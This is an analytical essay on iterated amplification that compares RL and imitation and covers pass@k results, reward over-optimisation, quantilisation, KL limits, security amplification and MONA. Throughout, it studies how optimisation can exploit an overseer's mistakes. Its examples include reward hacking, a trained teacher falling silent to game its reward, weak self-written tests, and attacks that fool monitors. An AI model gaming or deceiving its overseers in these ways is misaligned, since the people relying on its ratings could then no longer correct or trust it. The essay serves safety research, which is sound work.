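Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a clear gap between GRPO and rejection sampling in a smaller, more controlled comparison. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on at most 100 problems. Each problem gave a range of integers and a list of operations, such as keeping the primes and adding up their digits, and had one integer as its answer. Although rejection sampling had 27 tuning runs and GRPO used one recipe unchanged, GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher on new problems, depending on the training set. Rejection sampling hardly changed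 the model's accuracy when it gave its single most likely answer. The untrained model scored 67.3%, and the three versions trained with rejection sampling scored between 65.9% and 69.6%.

Some of the gap arose because the filtered method used old samples. It drew all its attempts from the original model, whereas GRPO draws new ones from the improving model at each of 300 steps. Repeating the filtering three times, with new samples each time, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Xiong and colleagues tested a filtered method that resamples at every step, using a far larger set of questions. Chaudhry didn't test such a method, so the two results don't contradict each other. GRPO also learns from wrong attempts, which the filter discards, but the experiment didn't measure how much that contributes.

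The filter also favours easy questions, though this weakness is simpler to fix. With 192 attempts at each question, a question the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 173 examples, and one it solves 10% of the time supplies about 19. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes this bias. In Chaudhry's mixed training set, a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 examples.

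Keeping every correct sample gives each question, on average, the same weight that ordinary REINFORCE gives it at the start of training. Keeping one randomly chosen correct sample per question gives exactly the MaxRL weights. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of correct samples kept per question might narrow the gap between imitation and RL, but didn't have the computing budget to test it. Part of the gap may therefore come from how many correct samples are kept, rather than from either method itself.

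### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

If RL on checkable answers only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, enough sampling from the original model should find them too. An overseer could then search for these solutions and train the model to imitate them. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

RL can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose the original model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

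In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models were ahead at small k, but their original versions overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved, and found that the original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25. Training a model to copy a stronger teacher, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

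Later experiments have found the same thing on a smaller scale. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose single-attempt success rate rose by 2.1 points after RL, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In Chaudhry's experiment, no method raised pass@64 above the original model's, but the original model had already solved 98 of 100 problems, so there was almost no room to improve.

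In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens account for the gain from RL, which had raised a model's success on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. With the replacements, the original model also solved more problems in 256 attempts than the RL model did, 67.5% against 61.4%. So the original model could write most of a successful solution itself if a small share of its tokens were replaced. Those replacements can matter a great deal, however, since solutions written with them were nearly twice as long as the original model's.

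The best evidence that RL can extend a model's range comes from changing the training method. MaxRL improved success at large k over both the original model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. This suggests that the losses Yue and colleagues measured are specific to particular RL methods. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for choosing the order of the training problems. Standard RL gets no signal from problems the model never solves, so it can't learn from the problems that most need a new approach.

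*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL on solvable subtasks can build long chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,100 attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is only 2%. If RL on the individual steps raises the success rate on each to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. Whether to call this a new ability or five old ones made more reliable seems mostly a question of wording.

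A model may be able to do each step but lack the skill of combining them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned two functions separately learned through RL to apply one to the output of the other. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, a model that could do each part of an algebra problem did not improve through RL without first seeing worked examples with two parts. With those examples, it learned through RL to solve problems with three to five. Qu found the same pattern in three small language models. Some could reliably execute every part but learned nothing from RL because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of demonstration was enough for RL to start working.

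*OMEGA* (2025) also found limits on how well RL teaches models to combine skills. RL on pairs of mathematical skills raised scores on problems that needed both, but only when the skills were closely related. The largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a different strategy from the one in training.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) offers the most suggestive evidence of discovery. On several programming tasks, models from two families plateaued at very little reward for a long time, then improved abruptly. The paper concludes that RL can find new procedures. The jump shows that a long run of failures is poor evidence that RL has nothing left to find, but it leaves open whether the original model already had a tiny chance of writing the solution or acquired that chance during the plateau.

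### What experiments can say about the unlimited case

No finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be fairly confident that its pass rate is below about 0.3%. An answer with probability one in a million would go unseen in 99.9% of such tests, and it would take about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Since a softmax model gives every permitted answer some probability, with unlimited attempts it is certain to solve any problem that has a permitted correct answer, both before and after RL. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random words would eventually form a correct solution, and say they are interested in practical numbers of attempts.

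Their measurements also depend on how they drew the samples. At each word, they sampled only from the most likely options that together cover 95% of the probability. This rules out some answers however large k is, so a curve that levels off doesn't show the model's limit.

So the dispute over pass@k is about how much computation it takes to find solutions, and neither side's results could overturn Saunders's claim. If RL solves problems that the original model doesn't solve in 256 attempts, an unlimited search of the original model's outputs might still find the solutions. If RL makes the model stop finding some solutions, that training run has failed to reach its optimum, but his claim assumes that training reaches it. The experiments also check answers with a fixed program, whereas an amplified overseer's ratings should improve as her helpers do.

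Experiments can still show which of the idealised conditions fail at realistic budgets, and how badly. They can sometimes also test the direction of a trend. Swamy and colleagues' explanation implies that the advantage of online training should vanish with unlimited data, because enough examples would settle every choice the model has to make. When they varied the number of comparisons, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points. They take this to mean that closing the gap would require far more data than they had. That may be right, but the result would look the same if no amount of data could close the gap.

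## Whether unlimited search exploits the overseer's mistakes

The experiments with many samples mostly relied on programs that check whether an answer is correct. An amplified overseer makes mistakes, so a search for the answer she rates highest may find a bad answer that she overrates. Both of Saunders's updates converge to the overseer's highest-rated answer, so they perform a task only if that answer is actually good.

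Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Saunders's post. Suppose some bad answer earns a higher rating than any good one. Dai argued that if RL runs for long enough, it will sample that answer, the update will make it more probable, and eventually the model will give it most of the time.

If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance p of being such an answer, the chance of finding at least one in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. That is about 63% after a million samples and over 99.99% after ten million. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula to show the benefits of sampling, with an example in which a model that is right 10% of the time has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one right answer in 50 attempts. More sampling therefore raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also the chance of finding a bad one with a higher rating.

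Suppose one sample in a thousand is a good answer that the overseer rates 0.9, one in a million is a bad answer that she rates 1, and she rates everything else lower. If she keeps the highest-rated of N samples, the results are:

| Samples | Chance of meeting the bad answer | Chance of ending with a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.2% |
| 7,000 | 0.7% | 99.2% |
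| 100,000 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Longer training can do the same damage gradually. The staged training described earlier multiplies each answer's probability by its rating at every stage. Suppose the model starts by giving good answers, rated 0.9, almost every time, and the bad answer, mistakenly rated 1, once in a million times. After 100 stages the bad answer still has less than 4% of the probability. It overtakes the good ones at the 132nd stage, and after 200 stages it has over 99.9%. The average rating rises the whole time, so an overseer who watched only the ratings would think training was going well.

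### Is imitation any safer?

Saunders agreed with Dai about the danger but thought it affected both versions. His imitation overseer searches the same answers and trusts the same ratings, so she finds the same bad answer and the model copies it. This holds if she searches without limit, but not if she stops early, as the cautious overseer Dai had described does.

In a later discussion, Dai said he was still puzzled by the move from imitation to RL, because the problems with imitation seemed less serious and easier to solve. Christiano answered that designers have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway. Searching over many actions for the one with the highest estimated value is a good algorithm, and he thought a competitive system would need to use it once deployed, however it was trained. Amplification also optimises by itself, because it strengthens any optimising the individual people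 do. An insecure overseer would therefore cause trouble even without RL.

Dai replied that a search by the overseer is likely to be safer than a search by the training process, because the overseer knows what the situation is. She can decide how many candidates to test and how to generate them, and she can avoid the kinds of proposal she is most likely to misjudge. For example, she might try every possible street in Ramanujan's puzzle but stop after ten drafts of a speech in favour of a dam. The training process searches blindly, under limits that a designer chose in advance for every situation.

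This seems to be a real advantage for imitation, but its size depends on how well the overseer knows where her judgement is weak. If she could recognise every misleading argument in advance, she would hardly need protection from them. RL could also gain some of this advantage if designers asked her how far the training should search for each question. It would be harder to make RL generate candidate answers the way she does.

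*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, partly supports Dai. It compares how much incentive different kinds of training give a system to exploit the models that help supervise it. It estimates that the incentive is high for RL on a learned reward and for recursive reward modelling, and low for imitation amplification. However, it rates the *ability* to exploit as "high" for imitation amplification, because the system is built from copies of its own helper, and the overall risk as "medium". One bad reply could spread through the tree of questions. These ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgements and were not tested by experiment.

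### Measurements with imperfect ratings

Researchers can measure over-optimisation if they have a better rating to compare with the one they optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the labels. The researchers then optimised answers against a small model and scored the results with the large one.

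They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one, much as Saunders's overseer does in her search. The alternative was ordinary RL. In both cases the large model's score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the fitted curves were:

- for best-of-n, d(α − βd);
- for RL, d(α − β log d).

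α and β depend on the reward model, but whatever their values, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. The RL curve does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. If extrapolated, both formulas predict a loss that grows without limit.

RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the two curves can't be compared directly by KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small model, the curves looked much more alike, although RL reached a somewhat higher peak. This supports Saunders's view that the danger comes from searching against flawed ratings, whichever method is used.

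Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They modelled answers as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and proved that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of answers relevant to a given question. Beyond a certain point, then, a larger K can't raise this ceiling without more data. If every comparison is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a third.

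The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest proxy, the peak true reward followed the square root of log M very closely (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). An idealised form of RL, which reweighted the sampled answers without training a model, gave nearly the same results as best-of-n. The pattern also held when noise flipped about a third of the labels.

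*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n over-optimises when n is large and the reward model's error stays fixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the practical limit at roughly 64 to 256 samples, but this can only be a rule of thumb because the limit depends on how good the reward model is.

Unlimited computation would remove one source of error in these experiments. The small reward models went wrong because they had seen only some of the large model's judgements, whereas Saunders's overseer can rate every answer herself. But her ratings may still differ from what people want, and Gao and colleagues say that their set-up doesn't capture this. Their models also couldn't deliberately manipulate a judge. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this adversarial failure is especially hard to see at low levels of optimisation, so its absence from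 small experiments isn't very reassuring.

### Checking harder and rejecting more

Saunders thought the plan had to be making the amplified overseer robust, and he hoped to do this in two ways. He admitted that both were still unproven.

His first was that she could put more effort into checking each new sample as the search went on. If every deceptive answer stops working once the overseer has some finite amount of computing power, she might search forever without accepting one. But her checks have to improve quickly enough. Suppose the chance that the k-th sample fools her is one in a million divided by k². The expected number of mistakes in an endless search is then under two in a million. If the chance falls only as 1/k, the expected number grows without limit, although after a trillion samples it is still only about 30 in a million.

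More effort by the overseer may not expose every deception. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of its games. Giving KataGo more search made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked at up to ten million search steps. The result shows that much more search can leave the same weakness in place, but it is only a warning, because a Go program's evaluations are quite unlike a tree of people checking each other's reasoning.

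His other hope was that she could reject many plausibly good answers in order to avoid bad ones. Suppose she accepts one good answer in 100 and one bad answer in 10,000. The ratio of good answers to top-rated bad ones in the table's example then improves from 1,000 to 1 to 100,000 to 1. A search for the highest rating will still eventually end on a bad answer, because only one has to get through. But if she takes the *first* answer that passes, she is wrong about once in 100,000 searches, however long each search is allowed to run. Being this strict may make her fail at a task whose only right answer looks suspicious, like the report of a vibration that no engineer had thought of.

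### Staying near a trusted policy

Dai suggested replacing maximisation with *quantilisation*, choosing at random among the top-rated share of the answers a trusted policy would give. *Embedded Agency* explains it with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe, while someone optimising as hard as possible might always pick the rotten one.

If the share is the top 1%, no answer can become more than 100 times as probable as it was under the trusted policy. The probability of a bad answer can rise from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. The same limit applies to good answers. The probability of a brilliant answer can rise from one in a billion to at most one in 10 million, so a model that has to find such answers will nearly always fail.

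Christiano suggested either something like this or a limit on KL divergence, to keep the trained policy near an attempted imitation. A KL limit is looser because it restricts an average. With a limit of 1 nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), a policy can raise the probability of a bad answer from one in a million to about 9.5%. With 10 nats, it can raise it to 76%. A quantiliser with a KL divergence of 10 nats chooses from the top 1/22,026 of answers, so it can give the bad answer at most 2.2% of the time.

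In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model. It worked like stopping training early, though they warned that this result could depend on their settings.

Whether a penalty is enough also depends on how often large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if large errors in the reward are rare enough ("light-tailed"), loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the model they started from.

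Suppose the overseer's errors exceed t with probability 1/t², so an error above a million has probability 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats from the original policy, yet its average reward rises by at least 1,000. If the errors were normally distributed, an equally rare error would be only about seven standard deviations above the mean, and the same change would raise the average reward by about 0.007 standard deviations.

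Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future rewards may not be. An overseer who rates everything between 0 and 1 avoids this failure, because no single error can be enormous. She can still rate a bad answer 1 and a good one 0.9, and RL can find the bad answer if the penalty is weak enough.

### When the trusted policy is an imitator

A KL limit also needs a trustworthy model for the policy to stay close to. In iterated amplification this would presumably be a model trained to imitate the overseer, and such a model can assign some probability to things she would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that RL can exploit this.

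Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could have produced the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the demonstrator, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then pursues high reward. The demonstrations so far fit both programs equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator gives the second program about a millionth of the weight of the first. An RL policy can then switch to seeking reward after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 20 bits, or 14 nats. More demonstrations hardly help, because it takes an extremely long time to run out of simple events that have never happened.

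Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply scored 0.5, which is neutral. They limited the KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the trained model's in 88.7% of comparisons. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently, and GPT-3.5 preferred the original in 84.7%.

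Ten nats corresponds to a behaviour found in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the trained policy was probably further from people than from the model that imitates them. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, and in particular it doesn't show that policies with nearly the highest reward are usually simple.

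If imitation is perfect, as Saunders assumes, this gap between the imitator and the overseer disappears. Anything she never does has probability zero, and no policy at a finite KL divergence from her can do it either. For imperfect imitation, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a cautious imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator for help with the probability left over. Suppose one plausible model of her gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses the lower figure for each, 0.6 and 0.3, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time.

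If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator gives no action more probability than the demonstrator does, so staying close to the imitator also means staying close to the demonstrator. The requests for help become rare over time. Iterated amplification would suit this method well, since the amplified overseer can answer these requests. But the ideal version is impossible to compute in practice, and the 2024 paper left open how to approximate it.

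### Making the overseer harder to attack

Christiano mostly hoped to solve the problem through *security amplification*, a plan he sets out in *Universality and security amplification*. The plan is to combine many people, or models of people, into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. An attack here is a series of messages that makes a normally cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage.

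Voting among copies of a person isn't enough, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all. Voting does make random failures rarer. If three copies each fail at random once in a thousand times, a majority of them fails only about three times in a million.

His plan relies on the narrow view described earlier, in which each person ideally sees a piece of the question too simple to contain an attack. He measured a question's complexity by how rarely a random process would produce it, as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is its probability. An attack that turned up once in 10⁸ questions would have a complexity of about 27 bits. If every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on a person, nobody in the tree reads an attack. Each piece must therefore reveal little about the question it came from. By his calculation, if people split each question into 16 parts, each part has to leave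 out about five bits of information about the original. "When did this happen?" is a good part because it could belong to a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu.

Some of this is testable. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people could produce about 2 million. He suspected that people making even a little deliberate effort would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a team could check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack.

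Dai worried that splitting a task would itself introduce flaws, because it is a kind of programming and people make mistakes when they program. Christiano had already noted that the method removes only weaknesses that came from people and leaves any that the learning process adds. He also said that it couldn't directly protect an overseer from the model she is training, which RL amplification would need it to do. He later added that his proposed splitting procedure couldn't work on its own. His *Prize for probable problems* lists further ways the whole approach might fail. For example, amplification may magnify some errors, and worst-case guarantees may be impossible.

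Even if security amplification reduces the frequency of successful attacks from one in 10⁸ to one in 10³⁰, a search still has a 63% chance of finding one within 10³⁰ samples. That reduction would be an enormous improvement for any search we could actually run. But with unlimited search, Saunders's claim holds only if the allowed answers contain no successful attack at all, or if the overseer's checks keep improving faster than the search finds new attacks.

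### Rating outcomes and rating steps

How much an overseer has to get right also depends on what she rates. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that maximise a fixed reward for outcomes, whatever actions bring them about. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe reward must contain at least

(1/a) × D

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here a is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D measures how far the required level of safety is above the result of optimising an arbitrary reward.

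With a safety level of 0.5, an arbitrary-reward level of 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, this comes to about 2.3 million bits, or the text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains software. But their theorem treats the values of different outcomes as unrelated, except within groups where they are identical, so an overseer who can reason from one disaster to another should need much less information. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitable amount of optimisation near a safe starting policy can do better than none, which fits the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' measurements.

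*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes that an agent should learn from an overseer's foresight instead of from later outcomes. At each step the agent maximises its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. Ordinary RL rewards it for writing weak tests, because the program will pass them more easily. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from that later success, so it writes weak tests only if the overseer approves of them at the time.

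RL amplification already works like this when the overseer rates a single answer. The approach can also lose good plans, because an overseer won't reward a step whose purpose she can't see. *MONA* presents the method as replacing multi-step reward hacking with single-step reward hacking, which should be easier to deal with. Dai's objection concerns a single step, in which the overseer wrongly rates one answer above all the others. MONA therefore doesn't resolve this objection, though it does stop the agent from preparing a deception across several steps that each look harmless.

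### Can more computation make a task impossible?

Unlimited search can exploit the overseer's mistakes in RL amplification with direct ratings. In the example with one bad answer per million, moderate training could produce a model that nearly always answers well, but training to the optimum produces one that always gives the bad answer. Stopping early would prevent this failure, but Saunders's claim is about models trained to the limit.

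Imitation has the same problem if the overseer keeps searching for the highest-rated answer without stopping. But she can instead accept the first answer that she rates 0.9 or more. Good answers in the example are a thousand times as common as the bad one, so she is right about 99.9% of the time. More computation then makes the model imitate her more accurately without changing what she does. The extra computation can't make imitation unable to do a task it could do before, because designers can always tell her not to use it.

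RL can also keep the task if the overseer first finds an answer by this rule and then rewards the model for matching it. Capping her ratings at 0.9 is less reliable, because the good and bad answers would then tie and a model that always gave the bad one would also be optimal. With the right reward, Saunders's equality between the two versions still holds despite Dai's objection, but RL can no longer run an open-ended search for something better than the overseer would have chosen.

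Neither version can do much if good answers are rarer than bad answers that are rated higher. If the good answer turned up only once in a billion samples, an overseer who took the first acceptable answer would be right about 0.1% of the time. She would need more accurate ratings, and more computation provides them only where her mistakes come from too little checking. Extra checking can catch a false proof. But a plan for a city's transit system may win approval by appealing to a prejudice that everyone in the tree shares, and more checking by the same people won't reveal the problem.
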